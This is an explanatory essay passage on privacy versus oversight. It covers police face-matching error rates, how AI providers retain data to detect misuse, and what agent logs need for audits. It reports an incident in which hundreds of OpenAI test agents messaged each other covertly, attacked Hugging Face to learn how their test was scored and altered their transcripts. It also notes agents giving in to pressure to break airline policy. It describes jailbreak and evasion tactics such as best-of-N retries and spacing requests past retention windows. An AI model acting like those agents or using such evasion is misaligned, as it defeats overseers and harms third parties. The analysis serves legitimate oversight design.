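### Twelve false alerts in three million faces

The figure British police quote most often comes from real deployments. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, Commissioner Mark Rowley said that more than three million faces had passed the force's cameras in 2025 with just 12 false alerts, or about 1 in 250,000.

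The recorded rate of false alerts is far lower than the tests would predict. At Mansfield's rate of 1 in 6,000, three million people would have set off about 500 false alerts. In Essex, the laboratory's estimate for a watchlist of 1,800 implies about 45 false alerts in 2.6 million faces, but the force recorded four.

Several things may explain why the street figures show fewer false alerts than Mansfield's estimate of 1 in 6,000. The Metropolitan Police now often uses a threshold of 0.64, at which Mansfield's volunteers had no false alerts. The software may have improved. The cameras may count one person's face several times, which would inflate the crowd count and make the error rate look lower. Mansfield's estimate is also uncertain, because it scales up from 12 alerts on seven people. Whichever of these explanations apply, the street figures are good evidence that false alerts are rare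 overall, and a critic who relied only on the 1 in 6,000 would exaggerate the danger.

False-match figures are no evidence about misses. When Essex's first deployments produced one false match in about 383,000 scans, Corsight's supporters could cite an accuracy of 99.9997%, the figure in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. A Cambridge test that began at around the same time found that the same software missed about half the people it was meant to detect.

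Twelve false alerts a year also reveal little about bias, since splitting them by race and sex leaves a handful in each group. A force could add up several years of alerts using only counts, without keeping any faces. It would also have to record the threshold, the software version and the make-up of the crowd and watchlist, or a change in any of these could look like a change in bias. In its trials between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police did not record the demographic breakdown of the stops, searches and arrests that followed, according to ITPro's *UK police fails ethical tests with "unlawful" facial recognition deployments*. Nobody can now reconstruct that breakdown from the counts that remain.

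## Whether misuse of AI models can be detected without keeping conversations

A face-matching system judges each passer-by separately, so deleting a non-match doesn't make it worse at recognising the next face. But someone can spread misuse of an AI model over many requests that each look harmless, and a provider that deletes every request after checking it may never see the pattern. In 2026 this led to a public disagreement between the American AI companies Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

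### Checking one request at a time

A business that builds on an AI model usually sends its requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The provider runs classifiers on this traffic to look for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malicious software. A classifier can block a response or raise an alert.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the customer's content out of the logs. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare today's request with last week's, or review the conversation behind an old alert to see whether the alert was right. If the provider learns of a new kind of attack, it can't search past conversations for earlier cases.

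Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. When a customer runs a long job in the background, OpenAI stores the response for roughly ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its file service until the customer deletes them, even under a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report it.

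Only approved business customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), not people with ordinary ChatGPT or Claude accounts. An attacker who wants to avoid leaving a record therefore has to steal an approved customer's credentials, work for such a customer, misuse a product that one has built, or set up a business and get it approved. Under OpenAI's rules, customers with ZDR are responsible for making sure their own users behave.

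### Harmless questions that add up

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A student or a network administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

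How strongly asking all three questions suggests an attacker depends on how many other users ask them too. As an invented example, suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to attackers. Each attacker has an 80% chance of asking each question in a given month, and 5% of the other accounts ask each one.

| | Attackers | Other accounts | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked one particular question | 80 | 50,000 | 0.16% |
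| Asked all three, if ordinary users' questions are unrelated | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| Asked all three, if 1% of accounts belong to security staff who ask them all | 51 | About 10,100 | 0.5% |

The second row supports keeping conversations. A provider that looks only at single requests cannot find the attackers, while one that can link requests gets a list of 176 accounts, more than a quarter of which are hostile. The third row is more realistic, since protecting a network involves asking many of the same questions as attacking one. To tell defenders from attackers, a reviewer would need to know more, such as whether the company being probed had agreed to a test.

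In another attack, best-of-N jailbreaking, a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of the variations and each attempt is independent, a user who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

A provider could catch this without keeping any text by counting blocked requests per account, which would show 299 failures. Stolen credentials may also show up in usage data, such as a sudden overnight jump in volume. OpenAI's rules treat usage data that contains no customer content separately from prompts and responses. A thief who kept to the customer's normal hours and volume would be much harder to spot this way.

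A count of blocked requests would not help detect the misuse in Houze's example, because the classifiers have no reason to block any of the three questions. The system would have to keep a record of what the questions were about. It could store a short summary instead of the full text, but a note that an account asked about weaknesses in a named company's software is itself sensitive. A more detailed summary is more useful for detection but protects less privacy.

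In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia also argues that a system must keep some information to detect behaviour over time. He says the two companies' real disagreement is about how much raw content they need in addition to the alerts.

### Anthropic requires 30 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and their responses, for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same model with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it now also applies to their successors, up to the 5.2 versions released in November. Customers could keep ZDR by staying on older models.

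Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason for keeping data, and adds that classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only when they can look across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case of this kind from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A safety system that checks single requests has no such memory. The case shows that such operations exist, but not how many of them 30 days of records would catch.

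Anthropic also bars its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for a reason such as an automated alert, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. This combines subject data with a strict operator record, much like a police database that logs every search.

The system deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless it has flagged the conversation or the law requires Anthropic to keep the data. A general policy that Anthropic published in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. If those periods apply here too, Anthropic could keep a wrongly flagged conversation about 24 times as long as an unflagged one.

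In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and called it essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Anthropic probably believes in the rule, since it adopted it expecting to lose business. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued only for a "meaningful period of time", without explaining why it should be 30 days.

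An attacker can evade any fixed retention period by spacing out requests. If an attacker asks Houze's three questions 16 days apart, the first and last are 32 days apart, and a system that keeps records for 30 days never holds all three at once. A longer period would force attackers to go more slowly, but it would also leave more data for a thief to steal.

### OpenAI keeps zero retention

On 19 August OpenAI told customers they could keep zero data retention on its most advanced models. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company agreed with Anthropic that the most serious risks may show only across several interactions, and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to find them.

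Under this system, the customer stores prompts and responses on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's automated software examines related interactions there for patterns. If it finds something, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI can then take enforcement action against the account, and a customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the conversation in an appeal. OpenAI also planned a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

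The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's announcement as a bid for customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule. The early testers reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks.

By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed more options than the August announcement, and some were less private. OpenAI may now withdraw zero data retention on a given model from a particular customer after giving written notice, and apply one of two other arrangements instead.

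In the first, "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on servers it manages and doesn't let staff read them unless the law requires it. OpenAI uses the second, "Safety Retention", when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

OpenAI has therefore reserved the power to do to individual customers roughly what Anthropic did to all of them. This seems a sensible compromise, since most customers keep their privacy and OpenAI can look more closely at those it suspects. But it has to become suspicious first, and it may have little evidence if it has kept nothing. It also has to give notice, so a customer who is misusing the model will know when to stop.

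For at least some services, Private Retention covers flagged content and a sample of requests. A sample is useful for estimating how often a classifier misjudges single requests, but poor for finding patterns across requests. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of requests, it would have only a one in a thousand chance of keeping all three of Houze's questions.

### Anthropic moves the records to the customer

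On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic still maintains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that detection requires storing data, but EFS lets customers store it in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including work on biological or cyber weapons and the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff.

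Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including banks and healthcare companies. Many understood why Anthropic wanted the records but couldn't easily let it hold them. They would have had to notify their own clients and change contracts to add another company that stores their data, and some were under strict rules about who could read legal or medical material. They accepted that someone might have to read an alert, as long as that person worked for them.

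EFS reached public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In the beta, each alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load the Safety Case into its usual monitoring software and look up the conversations itself.

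While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic let eligible ones use the Fable models with ZDR for internal applications. For several months, it therefore accepted the gap it had called essential to close, but only for selected customers. Presumably it judged that a large bank's internal software was unlikely to be the source of an attack. The classifiers still checked each request, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if someone misused it.

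| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Anthropic's EFS with all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations, with every access on record | Category and severity of the alert | No conversations |
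| Who reviews an alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| How long the content lasts | 30 days, or longer if flagged or if the law requires it | As long as the customer stores it | The customer's own policy, according to The Stack |
| Child sexual abuse material | Legal duty to report it | OpenAI keeps flagged images for staff to review | Legal duty to report it |

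Each part of EFS is optional, so a customer could store its own data but still let Anthropic's staff review alerts. The 30-day rule also works differently for customers who use Claude through another company's cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Anthropic's rules have Amazon keep the stored data, and Amazon says that by default the model's maker doesn't receive it.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

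Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a bank's credentials are stolen, its security team wants to know immediately and can cancel them within minutes. The team can also check things that no outsider could find in the conversations, such as whether the bank had hired someone to test its defences. For the security staff in the third row of the first table, the customer's review would therefore be much better than Anthropic's.

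Alerting the customer works less well when the person responsible for the misuse is senior or the company profits from it. A small firm set up as a front for fraud would ignore the alerts. OpenAI's system has an advantage over one that alerts only the customer, because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of the misuse and can suspend the account.

EFS depends more on choosing trustworthy customers. Anthropic decides who is eligible, and its usage rules still apply. But some companies that build products on Claude may offer ZDR to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the user. Help Net Security also notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. An overworked team may close alerts without reading them properly, as happened with the audit records for American number-plate readers.

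A dishonest customer that controls the storage might also delete conversations before the software examines them. The provider knows how many requests it answered, so it could guard against this by checking that the customer's store holds the same number, but matching counts wouldn't show whether someone had changed the text.

Storing each customer's records separately may create another gap in detection. Suppose a thief steals credentials from ten companies and runs a tenth of an attack through each. If Anthropic holds all ten sets of conversations, it can compare them. If they are in ten separate stores under ten sets of keys, the software would need a way to link them, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether it has one. Linking them would be even harder on Amazon's and Google's clouds, where, Pogorelec reports, each cloud company runs the safeguards itself and the data never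 leaves its environment. OpenAI could compare the alerts it receives from different customers, but only if each tenth of the attack is suspicious enough to trigger one.

### Correcting alerts that nobody at the provider can read

A provider that can read flagged conversations can count how many were harmless and adjust its classifiers, but it can't tell whether an alert was correct if it sees only a category and a severity. Suppose OpenAI receives 1,000 such alerts in a month, and customers appeal 20 of them by sharing the conversations to show that they were harmless. OpenAI then knows of 20 false positives, but the true number could be 20 or 800, because customers may not bother to appeal an alert that had no consequences.

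The appeals would also be a biased sample. Software companies can often share harmless conversations about their code, but law firms and drug companies may be forbidden to share conversations about clients or patients. The classifiers would then improve for customers with little need for privacy and stay poor for those who need it most. EFS has a similar limitation, since Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the customers' data to train its classifiers.

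Customers could tell the provider whether each alert was right or wrong without sharing the conversation behind it. If every security team did this, the provider could calculate the share of false positives in each category and notice when an update had increased that share. It would still not know what had caused the false positives. Some customers might agree to share a few conversations with names removed, and the provider could write artificial ones for the rest.

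*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges in detecting misuse without keeping conversations. The problem may grow as providers see even less of what users write. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI began piloting Private Inference, which uses isolated hardware to hide content from the company even while the model is processing it.

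### Data held by the customer is still data

Both newer designs let the provider say that it retains nothing, but the customer still keeps the conversations in its cloud account. A thief who breaks into that account can take them, and a court can order the customer to hand them over. The choice of server may therefore matter little to the people mentioned in the conversations, such as a bank's clients or a hospital's patients.

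There are still good reasons to prefer this arrangement. A thief who broke into a provider's central store could take thousands of companies' conversations, but one who broke into a customer's account would get only that customer's. A single court order would also cover fewer conversations than the 2025 order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT logs from a huge number of users. And a bank already holds most of what its employees paste into a prompt, so a copy in its own cloud adds less risk than a copy somewhere new. The prompts themselves are new, though, and a month of them could show what the bank's staff were worried about.

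The customer also pays for the storage and for each time the software reads from it. This gives the customer a reason to keep as little data as possible, which is good for privacy but may shorten the history that detection depends on. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how far back its software looks. Disclosing that period could help attackers work out how long to wait between requests, but customers can't judge whether the storage is proportionate without knowing it.

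### What would settle the argument

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper for details of Private Retention. In August OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to any content it stored for them, so that its staff could not read it. The documentation's rules for Private Retention mention encryption but not who has the keys. They also allow staff to read the content if the law requires it, which staff could do only if somebody gave them a key. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also referred customers to a white paper on the threats to the data Anthropic stores.

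Even a detailed description of keys and storage can show only how private a system is. To judge how much safety stored conversations add, we would need to know how much misuse the same software catches with and without them. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September 

announcement gives such a figure.

Either company could measure how much detection depends on stored conversations by planting cases whose answers it knows, much as police do to measure missed faces. A team could stage 200 attacks over several weeks, each made of requests that look harmless alone, and hide them in ordinary traffic from customers who had agreed to take part. The detection software would then go through the same traffic three times, first seeing one request at a time, then also having access to stored scores and short summaries, and finally having the full text.

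If the software caught 20 attacks on the first run, 130 on the second and 140 on the third, there would be little reason to keep anyone's full conversations. The case for Anthropic's original rule would be much stronger if the results were 20, 40 and 140. The team could repeat the third run with 7, 30 and 90 days of records to check whether 30 days is sensible, and count the innocent accounts flagged each time. The software would probably do worse against real attackers, because staged attacks include only the tricks the testers have thought of. Comparing the three runs would still be informative.

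## What an AI agent's log must contain for its actions to be reconstructed

Someone investigating an agent's mistake has to work out what happened in a single run and in what order, whereas an AI company looking for misuse searches many conversations for a pattern. A user can ignore a bad answer in a chat, but an agent's mistake may be hard to undo because agents act on other systems, for example by sending emails.

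*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that sends an email on someone's behalf. Suppose, with invented details, that a clerk at a furniture shop asks an agent to tell a customer why his delivery is late. The agent reads his record and that of another customer on the same delivery route. Its first draft names the other customer, so the shop's automated rule check blocks it. The agent removes the name and resubmits the draft. The check passes it to a supervisor, who approves it, and the agent sends the email. The next day the customer complains that the email gave him a stranger's home address.

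### Three records of the same email

The shop wants to know what happened, whether anyone broke its rules, and who was responsible. The answers depend on what it kept.

| Question | The email alone | The email and a list of tool calls | A full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the address come from? | Unknown | Probably the customer database | The other customer's record |
| Did the agent try to send something else first? | Unknown | An earlier attempt failed | Yes, and the rule check blocked it for naming a customer |
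| Did a person approve the email? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the supervisor |
| Who started the task? | Unknown | Unknown | The clerk |

If the shop has only the email, it can confirm the complaint and apologise, but it can't tell whether the agent looked up the stranger's address or the clerk pasted it in by mistake.

The list of tool calls might be: read customer, read customer, send email (failed), send email (succeeded). This is more informative, but it could mislead an auditor because it doesn't show why the first email failed. If the mail server was down, trying again was sensible, but if a rule blocked the email, the second attempt may have been a way round the rule.

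A full trace includes both drafts, the reason for the block and the agent's written reasoning. The auditor can see whether the agent looked for other personal details to remove or deleted only the name that the check had caught. (Written reasoning may not be a complete account of why a model did something, but it is better evidence than a guess.)

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues argue that a record has to meet five conditions before an auditor can reach a verdict that stands up to challenge.

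Action recoverability means that the record is detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did. A log that notes every database query but omits what the agent asked for and what it got back doesn't meet this standard, because the queries can't be reconstructed from it.

Lifecycle coverage means the record includes the stages around each action, such as blocks, retries, approvals and handovers to other agents. Current tools often omit these stages. Gaps are hard to interpret, because a log with no approval could mean that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. Marking the start and end of every stage would help, though the paper treats this as an unsolved problem.

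Policy checkability means someone can tell from the record whether the agent followed a given rule. Responsibility attribution means the record links an action to each person and system behind it, in this case the clerk, the agent, the mail tool and the supervisor.

Evidence integrity means that nobody could have changed the record unnoticed. An ordinary file that anyone with access can edit gives the weakest protection. An append-only log is better, a hash chain is better still, and a digital signature that an outsider can check is strongest. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that agents usually write to a simple log file, which a malicious add-on could overwrite.

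Existing logs also tend to be weakest at recording what the agent was authorized to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions it acted under. The shop's log might therefore contain every word of the email but not whether the agent was allowed to open the second customer's record.

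### How one missing field can defeat a rule

*Auditable Agents* proves a proposition about rules that a computer can check, each of which depends on certain fields in the log. If one of those fields is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however much else the log contains, because a program can't evaluate a condition without its inputs. Whoever designs a log therefore has to include the fields needed by every rule it will be used to check.

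Suppose the shop has a rule that after a block, a supervisor must approve the exact text that goes out. The log shows that the supervisor clicked "approve" at 10:42, but not which draft was on her screen. She may have approved the email the customer received, or an earlier version that the agent then changed. The shop can't tell which, for this email or any other sent after a block, no matter how many log entries of this kind it keeps.

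Adding 32-byte fingerprints of the approved draft and the sent email to the log would show whether the two texts were identical, without storing either text.

The proposition therefore helps people who want to keep less data. An organisation can write down its rules, work out which fields each one needs, and leave out the rest. The risk is that someone later asks a question the rules didn't anticipate, like the researcher who wants to know about people with glasses after the police have deleted the faces.

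A larger limitation is that the proposition covers only rules about procedure. The customer's complaint is that the email revealed personal information about someone else, and somebody has to read the email to settle that, whatever fields the log contains. The paper leaves open how far a computer could decide such questions from a log. Until one can, an organisation that keeps only procedural fields can show that a supervisor approved an email, but not whether the approval was correct.

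### The cost of checking and signing every action

Detailed logs can be kept without slowing an agent much. Nian and colleagues report results from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it happens. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then writes a signed record of the decision. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median delay, 200 calls would add less than two seconds to an agent's run, while a single response from the model can take 1 to 30 seconds.

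So speed is a weak reason not to keep records. But the delay doesn't include the time a supervisor takes to respond, and false alarms could add more delay than the logging does. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If that rate held in ordinary use, a task with 200 harmless calls would set off two or three false alarms.

Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but this was a small set chosen for the purpose, and the tool was tested by its own developers. They acknowledge both points, and that they have not audited a working system from start to finish. Aegis records which agent made a call more reliably than who delegated the task to that agent. In the furniture shop, it would have a good record of the block and the approval, but perhaps a poor one of the clerk's request.

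### What investigators lose with a partial trace

The best evidence on the value of a full trace comes from experiments that hide parts of it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems doing web research or fixing software. Experts marked the step at which each failure became inevitable and the agent or component responsible for it. The researchers then asked AI models to identify both from traces with different parts removed.

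| What the AI investigator could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Removing the inputs from the logs caused most of the difficulty in reconstructing what the agents did. Outputs show what each agent wrote and in what order, but not what information it had at the time. If the furniture shop kept only outputs, it couldn't tell whether the agent ignored an instruction about addresses or never received one.

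Inputs are also easy to lose. An agent's instructions may come from a mix of the shop, the software built around the model and the model's provider, so there may be no single company that has them all. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting incidents that involve agents, warns that misleading material in an agent's context may disappear before anyone investigates. It recommends recording where any outside data came from, and keeping the agent's memory as a numbered version, or in full if the agent can rewrite it.

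Even with everything available, the AI investigators found the right step only 30% of the time, and letting them rerun parts of the task raised that to just 33%. Early errors were especially hard to find in one of the systems, where the investigators located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but they still couldn't read inputs that nobody kept.

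An earlier benchmark, which recorded only outputs, produced similar results. The best method on it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The book recommends treating recording what happened and explaining why it happened as separate jobs. A complete trace can make a poor explanation attached to it look more convincing than it should.

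Some of the misses may not be mistakes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible failing steps, depending on what one thinks the agent should have done. The experts who labelled the 220 failures also disagreed fairly often about the step before they settled on an answer. In the shop's case, one could blame the agent for opening a record it didn't need, the rule check for recognising names but not addresses, or the supervisor for approving the email. Chen and colleagues place the failure at the last point where someone responsible for catching the error missed it, which here would be the supervisor. That verdict would be unfair if her screen showed only a summary of the email, and the shop would know this only if it had recorded what she saw.

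### When only the text survives

An investigator may have no log at all. The customer might forward the email to a solicitor, who would have only the text. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to prepare for this. Each agent slightly adjusts its choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with all the keys can then work out which agent probably wrote each passage.

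The researchers took transcripts of failed runs, removed the agents' names and tried to identify the agent at fault. Ordinary methods were right in 0% to 4% of cases without the hidden patterns and 21% to 24% with them.

The improvement is real but less impressive than it sounds. The ordinary methods did so badly partly because the agents' names had been removed from the transcripts. Picking at random from a list of four agents would be right 25% of the time. With the names left in, accuracy was about 33% to 54%, so a plain label on each message helped more than the hidden pattern. The technique also works only if every agent uses it from the start, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. It is a poor substitute for a log, but it may be useful for text that has left the company's systems.

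### Logs as a check on test scores

The furniture shop probably chose its agent partly on the strength of test results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust such results without reading the logs behind them. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show whether an agent solved a problem or found the answer online, or whether it failed because of a broken tool. It also doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from one in which the agent deleted a customer's files.

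Their main example is a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those where the more capable agents did worse. They had AI models review the logs and then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

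The average score of 13 models, counting a task as passed only if the model got it right all five times, rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after the researchers removed the faulty tasks. These figures imply that the models averaged under 2% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails always raises the average, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the tasks were faulty. The specific fault the researchers found in each task is stronger evidence, because they could hardly have identified it from the scores.

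The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two older models had roughly equal scores. That difference would matter to a shop whose customers argue about refunds.

One objection to using AI models to read the logs is that somebody then has to check the models. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the models are imperfect, but argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. That seems right for a customer service conversation, but is less certain for an incident that involves hundreds of agents.

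### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed public account of what it takes to reconstruct such an event is probably *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

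Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though METR reported that it had lost nothing important to its conclusions except where its report said otherwise.

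The agents' reasoning and messages suggested that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. From their actions alone, one might assume that they wanted to steal the answers. The reasoning and messages also showed that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know both things.

The investigators' understanding also depended on which transcripts they received. OpenAI first gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added a much larger set, covering agents that had used the main message board whether or not they took part in the attack. METR substantially revised its report as a result. Searching for signs of an attack is a reasonable way to start, but it tends to leave out the agents that held back and the events that led up to the attack.

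The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. So the investigators had to estimate them and test their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Some activity was missing from the transcripts altogether. To estimate how much, METR searched them for the actions that had produced a random sample of 100 messages. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. A sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. METR could make this estimate only because it had a second record to compare with the transcripts. The furniture shop could make the same check by comparing its agent's log with the mail server's list of sent messages. Agents had also altered parts of some transcripts, and METR could not rule out other changes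 that it had missed.

The other difficulty was reading the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they often sided with the agents they were reading about, and one missed a large amount of data, which the investigators did not notice for some time. The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no case of the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one.

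Few organisations could afford an investigation like this, and a shop wouldn't spend $300 on every complaint about an email. Keeping everything is therefore not enough. A log also needs times, identifiers and links between related actions, so that an investigator can find the relevant part without reading the rest.

### The privacy cost of a full trace

The furniture shop's full trace would contain both customers' records, both drafts, the clerk's request and possibly the password or access token the agent used to send the email. The complaint was that one man had learned one address, but the trace copies that address into another file, where the shop's engineers and perhaps its software suppliers can read it. Customer data is copied this way on every run, including those where nothing goes wrong.

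*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed how records kept for accountability can turn into surveillance, as police body cameras have. For instance, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error has to be open to audit, but its audit trail may hold intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues think engineers can't resolve this alone, because someone has to judge how much privacy to give up for accountability.

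A full trace may still not help the person who was harmed, in the shop's case the stranger whose address the agent gave away. She didn't use the agent or receive the email, so she has no reason to suspect anything unless the shop tells her. If she does find out, she will probably want to know who allowed the agent to open her record, and Wang and colleagues found that logs often leave out this kind of information.

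*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for this kind of gap in 63 public research papers, technical documents and policies about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but only two clearly described a way to repair the damage after a wrong action, and only one gave people a way to challenge what an agent had done. The documents were chosen for their technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, but the difference between 37 and one is large. A company may also have a complaints process that it doesn't describe in public, though someone like the stranger would have little use for a process they couldn't find.

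### A tiered log

Several of these papers recommend treating the parts of a log differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that developers keep complete logs for a default initial period, extend that period if an incident needs investigating, and put redacted versions in incident reports. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, with separate retention rules for routine data and evidence. Shi and DiFranzo want different readers to have different views of the same record, linked by one identifier for each action. The furniture shop might combine these proposals as follows. The retention periods are only examples.

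| Tier | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action record | Times, software version, tools used, reference numbers of the customer records opened, permission relied on, blocks, approvals, and a fingerprint of each draft | Supervisors and auditors | Two years |
| Content | The clerk's request, the customer records as the agent saw them, the drafts, the agent's reasoning, and what the supervisor saw | Nobody by default, or an investigator who gives a reason | 30 days |
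| Incident file | The content from this one run | Investigators, and the people affected for the parts about them | Until the complaint and any appeal are over |
| Notice to the person affected | What the agent did with her data, who is responsible and how to complain | The person affected | As long as she wants |

No tier should contain passwords or access tokens, but the action record can note which credential the agent used. The shop also needs to store all these records somewhere the agent can't write to, so that the agent can't edit them.

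If the customer complains the next day, an investigator copies that run's content into an incident file and can answer nearly every question in the first table. The rest of that day's content expires on schedule.

If he waits six weeks, the content is gone, but the action record still shows the block, the second attempt and the supervisor's name. The customer presumably has his copy of the email, and the shop can use the fingerprint to confirm that it is genuine and is the version she approved. The shop will no longer know what the agent was reasoning about or what was on the supervisor's screen, which is a real loss but a much smaller one than if it had deleted everything.

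The shop could reduce the loss by automatically keeping content longer when a run contains a block followed by another attempt. But each false alarm might lead it to keep a customer's data longer for no good reason. At the 1.2% false-alarm rate in the Aegis test, a company whose agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day would wrongly flag 120 of them.

Automatic flags also miss some errors. If the agent had left out the name in its first draft, the rule check might have let the email through, and the shop would have had no reason to look at it. A small random sample of complete runs would help to find such errors, just as sampling helps to find wrongly rejected job applications.

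The action record reveals more about people than it appears to. A reference number can still be traced to a customer, and two years of entries would show how often each employee's work was blocked or corrected. The shop could limit access to named auditors and log each time one of them views the record, as police forces are supposed to do with their databases.

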